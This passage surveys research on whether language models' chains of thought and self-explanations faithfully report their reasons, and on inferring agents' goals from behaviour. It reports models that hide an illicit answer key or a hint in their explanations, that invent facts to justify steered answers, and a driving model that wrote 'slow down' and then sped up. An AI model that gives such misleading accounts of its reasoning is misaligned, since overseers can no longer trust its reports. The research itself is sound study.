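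Models acknowledged an illicit answer key more readily than an answer they had supposedly given earlier, possibly because an illicit key stands out as something to comment on. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints in logical puzzles but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. Young also cites Chen and colleagues, who found that when reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more often, their chains of thought still mentioned this less than 2 per cent of the time.

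### Thinking text and final answers

Many users read a model's final answer but not the thinking that precedes it. Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searches the two texts separately for words connected with the hint, using almost the same set of cases as the first study. Of the 10,506 cases, 55.4 per cent had such words only in the thinking, 32.4 per cent in both texts, 11.8 per cent in neither, and 0.5 per cent only in the answer.

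Some models almost never mentioned the hint in their final answers, even when it appeared in their thinking. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used words related to the hint in its thinking in 93 per cent of cases, but in none of its 819 final answers. For Qwen3.5-27B, by contrast, the hint appeared in the thinking but not in the answer in only 19.6 per cent of cases.

Searching for words probably exaggerates the difference, because long thinking is more likely than a short answer to contain a listed word by accident. The list for the earlier-conversation hint includes "consistent" and the list for the metadata hint includes "source", and either word could easily appear in thousands of words of thinking about a science question. But the words for the illicit answer key, such as "stolen" and "unauthorized", seldom turn up by chance in a discussion of chemistry. They appeared only in the thinking in 62.7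 per cent of those cases, so length alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

Someone who reads only the answer, which gives C and explains the chemistry, can't tell that the model had been given C in advance. Every sentence in the answer may be true, and nobody asked the model to list its influences. The model's thinking is much more informative, though in about one case in eight it contains no mention of the hint either.

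### Does leaving out the hint make an explanation unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue against drawing conclusions about faithfulness from hint experiments alone. A network's computation is spread over a vast number of activations, so any account of it in a few sentences must leave things out. They argue that a chain of thought that omits the hint may be incomplete without misreporting anything.

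They first reproduced the usual result with three small models. At least 80 per cent of the chains of thought did not mention the hint that had changed the answer. They then applied other tests to the chains that left it out.

One test replaces the chain of thought with three dots. A case passes if the answer changes, because the text was then helping to produce it. More than 20 per cent of the silent cases passed in many settings, and 60 per cent passed in the best one. Another test adjusts the model's weights until it has "unlearned" a single step of its reasoning, then has it answer the question again without writing out any reasoning. A changed answer suggests that the model relies on the content of that step even when it doesn't write the step down. Llama-3.2-3B passed this test in at least half of the cases where the researchers could apply it. Gemma-3-4b did better than Llama on the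 first test and worse on the second.

These results suggest that the text affects the answer. They don't show that it accurately explains the answer, because a misleading argument can affect an answer as much as an honest one. Claude used 0.8 to reach 4, but a reader would be wrong to think that it had calculated a cosine.

Zaman and Srivastava next tested whether the models would mention the hint if they had more chances. They generated 128 responses to each question and kept the n responses that switched to the hinted answer. If c of these mention the hint, the probability that at least one of k randomly chosen responses mentions it is

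faithful@k = 1 − (number of ways to choose k responses from the n − c silent ones) ÷ (number of ways to choose k from all n)

With the professor hint, gemma-3-4b scored close to 0.9 at k = 16, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. Extra responses made little difference when the hint was in the metadata or when black squares marked the suggested option. The researchers take the increase with the professor hint as a sign that the explanations that didn't mention the hint were incomplete.

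This is the weakest of their arguments. Suppose that 100 responses switch to the hinted answer and 10 of them mention the hint. One response drawn at random mentions it with probability 0.1, but 16 drawn from the 100 include at least one mention with probability 0.84. The score rises with k whenever some responses mention the hint and others don't, whatever the reason for the omission. It shows that the model can mention the professor, but a user normally sees one response, and the other 15 don't make that one more informative. The researchers accept that the score cannot distinguish the two interpretations in an individual case, and rely partly on the different results for different hints.

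Their causal mediation analysis is more informative. A hint can affect the answer directly, or it can change the chain of thought, which then changes the answer. The researchers separated these effects by mixing prompts and chains of thought from different runs:

direct effect = P(C, given the hint and the original reasoning) − P(C, given no hint and the original reasoning)

indirect effect = P(C, given no hint and the reasoning written under the hint) − P(C, given no hint and the original reasoning)

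Suppose C has a probability of 0.10 without the hint. Adding the hint but keeping the old reasoning raises this to 0.30, so the direct effect is 0.20. Removing the hint but inserting the reasoning the model wrote when it saw the hint gives 0.45, so the indirect effect is 0.35. In this example, the hint affects the answer more through the reasoning than directly, even if the reasoning never mentions the professor.

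For the professor hint, all three small models showed an indirect effect above zero on every task, even though the chains of thought analyzed did not mention the hint. The direct effect was usually larger for metadata, which gives the answer away, and the indirect effect was usually larger for the black squares. With the metadata hint, the reasoning of a bigger reasoning model, Qwen-3-32B, instead made the hinted answer less likely.

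The tests also relied on a language model that was poor at detecting mentions of the hint. Only 36 per cent of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31 per cent of the real mentions. The researchers therefore repeated the first two tests using only chains of thought that contained no hint words, and their findings did not change.

The objection succeeds against anyone who takes the omission of a hint as showing that the chain of thought played no part in the answer. It is less helpful to a reader who wants to know why the model chose C. She has evidence that the model would have chosen something else without the professor's hint, and the text omits this. If faithfulness comes in degrees, such a text might be partly faithful and still leave out what she most needs to know.

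Whether the model has also misstated its reason depends on how the hint worked. The professor's opinion may have led the model to consider arguments for C, which then convinced it, much as the position of the stockings may have led shoppers to believe that the last pair was softer. On an account that allows models to have reasons, those arguments could be its reasons, and the professor's opinion would only explain why it considered them. But if the model chose C on the professor's authority and then wrote arguments to support that choice, the text misstates its reason. An indirect effect doesn't show which happened, since arguments for C can raise the probability of C in either case.

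### Answers settled before the reasoning starts

A model's chain of thought is post hoc if the model has already settled on an answer when it starts to write, even though the answer appears at the end. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for signs of this in five fairly small language models trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length. The models answered yes-or-no questions about whether a sentence contains an anachronism, a statement about sport is plausible, an action is socially acceptable, or a conclusion follows from a few clues.

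The prompt ended with an instruction to think step by step, followed by a colon. The researchers recorded the activations at the colon, before the model had written anything, and built a probe from 500 questions of each kind:

w = average activations before a "yes" answer − average activations before a "no" answer

They then checked whether the activations for new questions pointed towards w or away from it. They scored the probe by how often the activations for a question the model would answer "yes" pointed more strongly towards w than those for a question it would answer "no". Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe scores 1. The scores were above 0.98 for anachronisms and social behaviour, between 0.81 and 0.96 for sport, and between 0.69 and 0.88 for logic. The larger Gemma model answered 65 per cent of the logic questions correctly without a chain of thought and 90 per cent with one,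 so it evidently worked out many of those answers while writing the chain of thought.

Replacing the chain of thought with dots changed no more than a fifth of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, which suggests that the models usually didn't need the text. But the text could still change their answers, so the early answer is more like a leaning than a final decision. When the researchers substituted reasoning that contained a small error implying the opposite answer, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms.

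The researchers tested whether the direction w affects the answer by adding or subtracting a multiple of it from the activations throughout the response. This made models change correct answers to incorrect ones more often than equally large changes in unrelated directions did. Sometimes the model invented a fact to support the new answer, such as that the footballer Lionel Messi was a basketball player. In other cases the facts were right but the conclusion didn't follow. One model stated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then concluded that this was implausible.

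Cox and colleagues argue from the invented facts that the push changed the model's answer without destroying its ability to reason. This is true of some cases. A language model classified 200 responses with altered answers, and in 47 it found invented facts that supported the answer. But in 108 it found both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow, and in 40 it found true premises with a conclusion that didn't follow. The push also continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may sometimes have acted directly on the word "yes" or "no". The researchers leave open how much of the effect arose this way.

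They repeated the experiments with one reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B. The probe was much less accurate on every task except anachronisms, and steering had a negligible effect compared with random pushes. They suggest that reasoning models rely more on the chain of thought to choose an answer. If so, the chain of thought would tell readers more about a model's reasons, but the evidence comes from a single model and one method of steering.

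A post hoc explanation can also be true. In one test sentence, a soldier at Iwo Jima speaks into his iPhone. A model might detect the anachronism before it writes a word, then explain that iPhones did not exist during the war. Its chain of thought would correctly report the reason for its answer, though it would not be deliberation, because the model had already decided. Similarly, a driver can correctly say afterward that she braked because of a child. But the steering experiments call for caution, because they show that these models can also write a supporting fact for an answer that nothing supports.

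### Cars that describe what they are about to do

A vision-language-action model receives camera images and instructions and outputs movements for a robot or a car. Some of these models write a chain of thought first. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, studied driving models that work in stages:

camera image → description of the scene → justification → manoeuvre → path

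If a fallen tree blocks the lane, the model might describe the tree and the clear lane beside it, justify going around it, name a lane change, and output a series of points for the car to follow.

Foutter and colleagues define two kinds of faithfulness. A model is mechanistically faithful if the written stages are the only route by which the image affects the path. If someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", the car's path should turn right, and the original image should have no other way to pull it back. Behavioural faithfulness requires only that the stages fit together. The researchers check five pairs:

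- the image and the description
- the description and the justification
- the justification and the manoeuvre
- the manoeuvre and the path
- the justification and the path

They point out that a model can pass all five checks and still compute its path without using the text. They also claim that a mechanistically faithful model must pass all five, which is doubtful. Suppose a reflection leads a car to write that there is an obstacle on the right, and the car steers left because of this sentence. It fails the first check because the description doesn't match the scene, yet the text states the reason the car acted on. The checks therefore combine two questions: whether the car perceives and reasons well, and whether it states the reasons it acts on.

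In a first study, a person compared the written reasoning of two versions of Alpamayo, a driving model, on 200 scenes. One version had learned from demonstrations, and the other had received further training by reinforcement learning. The further training often brought the model's path closer to an expert's, even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. This suggests that the path doesn't depend closely on the quality of the reasoning, though the researchers call the result inconclusive.

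They then trained a critic, named Pinocchio, to recognise pairs that don't fit together. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a language model that also accepts images, labelled the examples. It had earlier agreed with the majority of four human annotators in 87 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on the pair. The critic was 87 per cent accurate overall on examples held back from training. The researchers used its verdicts as part of the reward for a driving model. The table shows results for about 20,000 scenes from Germany. A lower path error means the path was closer to an expert's.

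| Training | Path error | All five checks passed (%) | Image and description fit (%) | Manoeuvre and path fit (%) | Justification and path fit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 6.12 | 27.7 | 48.0 | 60.1 | 43.2 |
| Reward for accurate paths | 4.17 | 43.4 | 51.7 | 73.6 | 59.1 |
| Reward for reasoning like an expert's | 4.28 | 57.5 | 76.9 | 78.3 | 64.8 |
| Reward for accurate paths and Pinocchio's approval | 4.32 | 61.4 | 69.2 | 82.5 | 71.1 |

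Pinocchio made the stages more consistent with each other but slightly reduced accuracy, and almost four in ten responses still failed at least one check. Gemini also scored these results, and the critic had learned to imitate Gemini's scoring, so some of the improvement may only be closer agreement with Gemini. The reward doesn't specify how the model should make the stages consistent. The model can base the car's path on its justification, or it can choose the path first and write a justification to match, and an observer who sees only the finished response can't tell which it did.

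The researchers also ran a more causal test, having Gemini paint a hazard into 66 of the German scenes, such as a fire, a car coming the wrong way or a falling cyclist. A faithful model should change both its text and its path. In one scene, the model rewarded only for accurate paths wrote that it should slow down, then sped up. A newer version of Alpamayo wrote that it would yield, but steered without braking. The model trained with Pinocchio gave a suitable justification and braked.

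That scene is not typical. The model trained with Pinocchio responded suitably in both text and path, with the two properly connected, in 7.6 per cent of the scenes, compared with 4.6 per cent for Alpamayo. Foutter and colleagues call this a 1.6-fold improvement, but the percentages represent about five scenes and three, which are too few to show a real difference.

The Pinocchio model's path responded suitably to the hazard in 31.8 per cent of scenes, but its written reasoning did so in only 18.2 per cent, so in at least nine scenes the car acted suitably without stating a suitable reason. Either the hazard influenced the path by some route other than the text, or the car would have driven that way anyway. The images can't show which explanation is right, but the researchers' definition of mechanistic faithfulness suggests a test. An engineer could leave the painted cyclist in the picture,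 replace the written manoeuvre with "keep speed", and see whether the car still brakes.

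## Can a model learn to report its own reasons accurately?

Language models' explanations often leave out factors that changed their answers. If this happens only because the models haven't been trained to mention those factors, more training should help. But if a model has no access to what changed its answer, training can only teach it to guess better, and another model could learn to guess just as well.

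One can tell these cases apart by comparing the model with an outsider, as Nisbett and Wilson did with people. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for language models. Its privileged access hypothesis is that a model trained to explain its own internal computations does so more accurately than a different model trained to explain those same computations. A model with privileged access has information about itself that an outside observer could not get from its behaviour.

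### Would the answer change without the hint?

Li and colleagues recorded how the language model Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the end, such as "Hint: A". They then trained a copy of Qwen to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer, and to what. They also trained a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the same examples and tested both on new questions.

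In another experiment, Qwen completed sentences such as "Paris is the capital of". The researchers replaced some of its activations with those from a sentence about Rome, and the explainers predicted whether the completion would change, and to what. The table shows how often they got the whole prediction right.

| Model that explains Qwen3-8B | Removing a hint (%) | Replacing activations (%) |
|---|---|---|
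| Qwen3-8B, trained to explain | 83.4 | 64.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to explain | 58.1 | 54.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9 | 5.0 |

Training made the largest difference. Without it, Qwen predicted a change in only 8.6 per cent of the hint cases, although the answer changed in about half of them. But Qwen also learned to explain itself better than Llama learned to explain Qwen, especially with hints, which supports the hypothesis.

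Qwen could have this advantage without observing its own workings. To predict what the target would answer without the hint, the copy can process the question as the target would, because it has much the same knowledge and makes much the same mistakes. Llama has to learn from examples where Qwen goes wrong. Similarly, a woman who wonders whether she would have booked the larger room for five people can imagine the request and notice what she is inclined to do. That gives her a better basis for her answer than a colleague has, even if she has not inspected her own mind.

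### Putting activations into words

Li and colleagues also trained models to describe activations directly. They took a pattern in the target's activations that is strong at some words and weak at others, and inserted it into the explainer's input in place of a word. The explainer then had to describe what makes the pattern strong. For a pattern that is strong at "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description would be "city names".

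An activation oracle extends this idea. It is a language model trained to answer questions in plain English about activations it is given. Barez and colleagues cover one such method, LatentQA, which fine-tunes a language model to describe activations in words. An engineer with an oracle trained for the delivery robot's network could give it the activations from the junction and ask what they indicate about the right corridor. With a probe, she would have to decide in advance what to look for.

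A fluent description can still be wrong. Li and colleagues therefore test descriptions with a simulator, a language model that receives only the description and a new text:

1. Given the description "city names", the simulator predicts how strong the pattern will be at each word.
2. The target reads the same text, and the researchers record how strong the pattern actually is.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths, multiplied by 100.

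They trained several models to explain Llama-3.1-8B in this way. The table shows how closely the models' descriptions of new patterns matched existing descriptions, as judged by a language model. It also shows the models' simulator scores for describing all of a layer's activations at a word together, which they had not been trained to do.

| Model that explains Llama-3.1-8B | Match with existing descriptions | Simulator score for whole activations |
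|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, an earlier version | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, a larger relative | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with activations aligned first | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Description of the most similar training pattern | 58.5 | 38.9 |

The earlier version of Llama explained the target as well as the target explained itself, so the explainer did not have to be the same model. Having similar internal representations seems to have been enough. The larger Llama also did much better when the researchers first trained a conversion from the target's activations to its own. Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned versions of a model explain it better than other models do, but for these descriptions the evidence supports only the weaker claim that closely related models explain it better than others do. Similar models also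 need fewer training examples. With 0.8 per cent of the training patterns, Llama reached 71 per cent of its final score for matching existing descriptions, while Qwen reached 35 per cent of its own.

A good simulator score shows only that a description predicts when a pattern is strong. Finding out what the pattern does takes a causal intervention, as with a probe.

Oracles need another check because activations also carry traces of whatever the target has just read. An oracle might recover that text and infer the rest from it. To test for this, researchers can give a second model only the text and see whether it answers as well. They can also train the target to follow a secret rule and check whether the oracle reports the rule for that model but not for a copy without that training. Li and colleagues warn that in high-stakes cases people must always validate such descriptions with more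 rigorous methods.

### Planting a preference

It is easiest to check a reported reason if the experimenter put it there. Plunkett and colleagues (2025) devised a way to do this by training models to choose according to hidden preferences. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, use the same design with 100 fictitious characters. One of them, Gregor Samsa, has preferences about washing machines. Each character has five randomly chosen weights, one for each attribute of the product, and these determine which of two products is better:

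value of a product = sum over its attributes of (weight × position in the attribute's range)

The position runs from 0 for the lowest possible level to 1 for the highest. Suppose Samsa gives capacity a weight of 0.6 and noise a weight of −0.3, and the machines are otherwise equal. Machine A has a capacity of 0.5 and a noise level of 0.2, so its value is 0.30 − 0.06 = 0.24. Machine B has a capacity of 0.7 and a noise level of 0.9, so its value is 0.42 − 0.27 = 0.15. The model should choose A, because under these weights A's lower noise is worth 0.21 and B's larger capacity is worth only 0.12.

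During training, the model sees only pairs of products and the correct choices. The researchers later estimate the weights that best fit its new choices. In separate conversations, they ask it to write down the weights. They then calculate two correlations:

decision performance = correlation of the weights in its choices with the planted weights

accuracy of self-report = correlation of the weights in its choices with the weights it reports

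The weights are random, so the model can't get them right by saying what people usually want from a washing machine. It also can't look back at its own choices, because they are not in the conversation.

Atkinson and colleagues trained models of several sizes from the Qwen3 family, and all of them learned to choose well. Only the largest, with 32 billion weights, showed signs of learning to report its new preferences accurately. In a further training run, that model's decision performance was already 0.82 at an early checkpoint, but its self-report accuracy was only about 0.25. At a later checkpoint, decision performance was 0.92 and self-report accuracy was 0.83, although the researchers never trained the model to report anything. Testing only the model's choices at the early checkpoint would not have revealed that its self-reports were mostly wrong.

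Two of the smaller models, with 4 and 8 billion weights, ended up with negative correlations, so their reports tended to reverse the preferences they acted on. The long delay between choosing well and reporting accurately may be peculiar to Qwen. When the researchers repeated the experiment with two of Google's Gemma models, only the larger one gave accurate reports, but it did so without a long delay.

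The planted weights determine what the model chooses, so an accurate report of them gives the user what she needs to explain the choice. The model may still be learning facts about Samsa and not about itself, since the question asks what preferences Samsa would have, and an actor can describe a character's tastes without sharing them. The model might also store one set of weights for choosing and another for talking about Samsa, and the two could later diverge.

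### Which representations can a model put into words?

Atkinson and colleagues looked for this difference inside the 32-billion-weight model. They had trained only small sets of weights added at each layer, leaving the original weights unchanged. They removed these sets one layer after another to locate the preferences. In the accurate model, removing them affected choices and reports five or six layers earlier than in the inaccurate one.

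The researchers suggest that a model can put a preference into words only if the preference is available early enough for the model to use its existing machinery for turning information into text. A preference that enters in the last few layers can still tip the choice between A and B, but few layers remain to turn it into a stated weight.

They tested this with a Qwen model of 14 billion weights, which does not learn to report accurately when they train all 40 of its layers. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers made its reports markedly more accurate, even though fewer weights could change. This is better evidence than the comparison of checkpoints, since a model late in training differs in many ways from an earlier checkpoint. Li and colleagues found a similar limit when their explainers struggled to describe activations from some other parts of the target, perhaps because the explainer's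 input layer could not use activations in that form.

Atkinson and colleagues also propose a test that doesn't require anyone to read the report. It estimates how much each part of the additional weights contributes to the choices and to the reports, then measures how similar the two patterns are. Across 32 pairs of models, the average similarity was 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones. Layer 38 was the most important layer for reporting in both groups. The most important layer for choosing was also layer 38 in the accurate models, but layer 49 in the inaccurate ones.

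Such a test would be useful for claims that nobody can check against behaviour. But in all 32 pairs, the researchers built the accurate model on the late checkpoint and the inaccurate one on the early checkpoint, so the test may be detecting some other difference between the checkpoints. It would be more convincing if it also identified inaccurate reporters built on the late checkpoint.

### Explanations that follow a change in behaviour

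Training a model to explain itself can change the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Suppose a model answers A with a hint and B without it, and is trained to say that removing the hint would change its answer to B. By the end of training, the model may ignore the hint and answer B both times. If it still gives the explanation it learned, it will describe how it behaved before training rather than how it behaves now.

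Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that models often describe their present behaviour instead. They trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original behaviour while discouraging changes in that behaviour:

quantity to minimise = error in the explanations + λ × change from the original behaviour

With λ = 1, some answers still changed. The researchers picked out the cases where an explanation true of the original model was false of the trained one. In questions with hints, the trained model's explanations matched its current behaviour 79 per cent of the time, although its training examples still described the old behaviour. The figure was 82 per cent for judgments about who was at fault in a personal story, where the model might be kinder if the story was in the first person. It was 63 per cent for decisions to refuse a request, which could depend on the user's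 stated role.

This effect disappeared with λ = 0, when the behaviour drifted further and the explanations fitted the original model better than the current one. Guo and colleagues suspect that the examples have to stay roughly true of the model while it learns. In one experiment they rewrote the examples at every training step so that a chosen share matched the model's current behaviour. A share of 70 per cent was enough for the effect, but at 60 per cent or less the explanations became poor altogether. Changing the learning rate produced some evidence against this account, so it is probably incomplete.

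The training examples don't have to come from the same model. Guo and colleagues trained Qwen on explanations of Llama's behaviour, which were true of the original Qwen in only 53 per cent of cases. The trained Qwen still described itself better than it described either original model, though its accuracy about itself fell from 88 to 69 per cent.

A test with nonsense questions makes imitation an unlikely explanation. The researchers trained Qwen to give arbitrary answers, which an outsider could not have worked out, to questions about invented things. They did not train it to explain those answers, but it predicted with 90.5 per cent accuracy how removing a hint would affect them. Another copy of Qwen, which had learned to explain itself but had never seen the nonsense questions, did no better than chance at explaining the first copy's answers.

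The explanation seems to draw on the same activations as the answer. When the researchers transferred activations from one question to another, the effects on the answer and on the explanation had a correlation of 0.89 across the places they tried, compared with 0.53 in the model trained with λ = 0.

This could help developers notice side effects of training. In one experiment, Guo and colleagues added training on warm, empathetic dialogue, which tends to make models more willing to agree with users, and the explanations changed to match the new behaviour. But the researchers' questions always specified which cue to consider. A user who asks why the model chose C may not know that the prompt included a professor's opinion, and then she can't ask what the model would have chosen without it. These experiments don't show that a model would pick out the professor's opinion from everything else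 it had read. Guo and colleagues also trained and tested each model on only one kind of cue.

### Rewarding reasoning that affects the decision

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) tried to improve the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Their agent, another version of Qwen3-8B, follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking is right at about 13 per cent of these points, for example when the group has accepted a wrong deadline. The agent may also have to explain a decision to stay silent.

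They trained some models with a reward for correct decisions and others with a bonus for reasoning that mattered:

reward = 1 for a correct decision, plus 0.3 if cutting the reasoning short would have changed the decision

The model earned nothing for a wrong decision. The researchers then compared the model's stated reason with a label for the type of help the conversation needed, such as correcting a fact or defining a concept. The reason matched the label in 37.8 per cent of cases before training and 47.4 per cent after training with the bonus.

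Mendi and Bent don't treat this increase as evidence of more faithful reasoning, for three reasons. First, a model trained without the bonus also rose to 42.5 per cent, about half of the way. Second, sorting the stated reasons into types is unreliable, and two people who sorted 120 texts chose the same type for only 38.3 per cent of them. Third, the label records what the conversation called for, which is a normative reason to speak. A model could name that reason correctly and still have spoken because of something else, such as a lull in the conversation.

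The bonus rewarded the wrong thing, because a model could earn it by depending on the presence of some text, regardless of its content. Cutting the untrained model's reasoning in half changed 27.7 per cent of its decisions, while replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler of the same length changed 40.3 per cent. Without proper reasoning the model speaks almost all the time, so any disruption pushes it towards speaking. The content of the first half accounts for only the difference of 12.6 percentage points. After training with the bonus, this difference was between 6.3 and 11 points in three separate runs, so the reasoning had not gained influence.

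Asking for reasons also came with worse decisions overall. When Mendi and Bent trained Qwen to output its decision directly, it missed 7.9 per cent of the occasions on which it should have spoken. The untrained model, using a chain of thought, missed 57.9 per cent, though it interrupted needlessly slightly less often. The direct version left no reasoning to check.

### Reading the probe before the text

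Mendi and Bent also used probes to compare the stated reason with the model's internal state. They concentrated on cases where the stated reason and the label disagreed. The untrained model had 89 such cases. At the end of the reasoning, the probe's reading matched the stated reason in 40.4 per cent of them and the label in 20.2 per cent. This might suggest that the model's stated reasons reflected its internal state.

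But by then the model has written the reason down, and its activations carry information about its own text. If it writes that the deadline is wrong, a probe may detect "factual correction" whether or not the deadline affected the decision, so a made-up reason could pass the same test. To find out whether the reason existed independently of the text, the experimenter has to read the probe before the model writes the reason down.

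Before the reasoning started, the probe matched the stated reason in 25.8 per cent of cases and the label in 34.8 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Mendi and Bent say the match with the stated reason largely disappears at this point in all their models. Their figures for the model trained without the bonus don't fit this claim well, since the probe matched its stated reason in 51.2 per cent of cases before and after. With only 84 cases, neither result is reliable.

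A probe run before the model writes its reasoning can also miss a true reason, because the model may work out that reason while writing. The untrained model does not seem to have decided before it writes. A probe for its decision scored 0.66 before the reasoning (guessing scores 0.5), hardly better than the 0.63 of a program that saw only the conversation. The probe's score was still below 0.7 three quarters of the way through the reasoning and reached 0.98 at the end. Failing to find the stated reason early is therefore not evidence that it is false, though finding it is evidence that it is true. To test whether the reason is false, the experimenter has to change it in the text and see whether the decision changes.

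### Does an accurate report require introspection?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that researchers have been too quick to credit models with introspection. They count a report as introspective only if it depends on internal states in a way that the input alone cannot explain (privileged access) and the model represents something about its own states, such as that it guessed an answer or that someone has tampered with its activations.

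Some well-known results fail the requirement of privileged access. Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025) sorted sentences into two groups by a model's activations, showed the model some labeled examples, and found that it could sort new sentences correctly. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's initial representations of the words, before any layer had processed them, and it did at least as well as the model. The model could therefore have succeeded by noticing what the sentences in each group had in common. When the researchers replaced the labels with ones unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always naming the larger group.

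Lindsey (2025) added a pattern representing a concept to the activations of Anthropic's Claude models, which sometimes correctly reported that someone had injected a thought. Singh and colleagues repeated this with other models and added trials in which nobody touched the activations but the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B rarely reported an injection in ordinary trials but often did in these. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third possible answer, the models still could not reliably distinguish a manipulated prompt from an injected thought. They may have noticed only that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues conclude that there is too little evidence to say the models introspect, which leaves open whether they can.

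The first of these criticisms applies less to the comparisons between Qwen and Llama. Llama received the same questions and the same training, so if the questions alone had been enough to predict how Qwen would respond to a hint, Llama should have learned to predict it too. Llama may have been a poorer learner, but the test with nonsense questions makes that explanation less likely in general, because the outsider in that test was another copy of Qwen. Neither comparison shows that a model represents its own states. Singh and colleagues make this point about a similar earlier study, in which the model might have been simulating its own response. They also cite Plunkett and colleagues' point that a model that reports planted weights may be drawing on stored knowledge about itself without monitoring its choices as it makes them.

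A correct simulation is as useful as introspection to someone who only wants to know whether a hint changed an answer. Simulation becomes less useful when the model can't recreate the conditions in which it acted. Suppose the office agent read a long email exchange and booked room B because one email said the lift to room A was broken. If the emails are no longer in its context when someone asks about the booking, the agent may work out what it would do with the request alone and report that it chose room B because eight people need a large room.

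## How can one tell what an agent was trying to achieve?

The office agent that has lost its emails can only guess why it booked room B, and the delivery robot can't explain its left turn at all. An observer can still try to infer what they were trying to achieve from their behaviour, as people do with one another all the time. If a woman runs towards a bus that is about to leave, we assume she wants to catch it. But she might be chasing someone who has just boarded with her handbag, and we couldn't tell which by watching her run. Learned agents present the same difficulty, but an experimenter can often put an agent back in the same situation, change one thing, and see what it does.

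### Working back from actions to rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would account for an agent's policy or recorded actions. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which produces a policy from a reward. Skalse and Abate credit Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell with the first formal statement of the problem, in 2000 (*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). Researchers have used the method to study animals, and to learn from demonstrations a reward that would be hard to write by hand.

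Even the designers of a robot, who know which reward they chose, may need to work out what it was trying to achieve. The reward only determined how training changed the weights, and the finished policy may pursue something else that happened to earn the same reward during training.

To infer a reward, an observer has to assume how the agent's actions depend on it. She might assume that the agent always takes the best action, or that it follows the Boltzmann rule, which makes better actions more probable but not certain. Suppose the robot goes left on 73 trips out of 100. Under the simplest version of the Boltzmann rule, she can calculate

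Q(left) − Q(right) = ln(0.73 ÷ 0.27) ≈ 1

A difference of 1 fits values of 7 and 6, but also 107 and 106. She still has to work out which rewards along the two routes would give totals that differ by 1. If the robot is half as sensitive to value as she assumed, the true difference is 2.

She learns even less from a robot that always takes the best action, because its behaviour shows only that going left was at least as good as going right. The robot might be trying to take short routes or to avoid the intensive care ward. A reward of zero for everything would also fit its behaviour, since all actions would then be equally good.

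More varied observations remove some of this ambiguity. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that if an agent trades off reward against keeping its choices random, its behaviour in sufficiently different environments determines the reward up to a constant. The observer has to know that the agent makes this trade-off.

Nobody knows the right rule for relating people's actions to their goals. Skalse and Abate note that most methods assume people discount later rewards at a constant rate and are indifferent to risk, although psychologists have found evidence against both assumptions. They cite experiments in which a wrong assumption of this kind led to large errors in the inferred reward.

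### The robot that wants the opposite

A beginner who loses every game of chess is still trying to win. An observer who assumed that he played well would conclude that he wanted to lose. To infer his goal, she needs to know how good he is at pursuing it, but she has to infer that from the same games.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed how serious this problem is in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide an agent into a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill and all its mistakes. They assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation and only has to divide its policy into R and p.

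Suppose a robot at a junction can go left or right, and always goes left. At least three combinations of reward and planner would make it do so.

| Robot | Reward for left | Reward for right | Planner | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Picks the highest reward | Left |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Picks the lowest reward | Left |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Goes left whatever the reward | Left |

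The first robot wants to go left and succeeds. The second wants to avoid going left and reliably does the worst thing it can by its own standards. They agree at every other junction as well. If −p is the planner that treats any reward as p would treat its negative, then

(−p)(−R) = p(R)

Reversing both the goal and the competence therefore leaves the policy unchanged. Observing the agent in more environments doesn't help, because the two robots would act alike there too.

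The rational and anti-rational robots are almost equally simple explanations if simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and its reward. Armstrong and Mindermann use this measure, and describing the anti-rational robot takes little more than two extra minus signs. They also argue that some absurd explanations of human behaviour are shorter than the sensible one, such as that a person wants to do exactly what he does at each moment and nothing else. The sensible explanation is longer because it has to specify where people go wrong and by how much. For example, an irrelevant number can affect what people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The claim that the sensible explanation is longer is a conjecture, and the results about simplicity assume that the programs are in a reasonable language,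 which nobody has managed to define.

Observers must therefore bring in assumptions about what agents are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and think people share many of them, which would explain why we agree about the beginner at chess.

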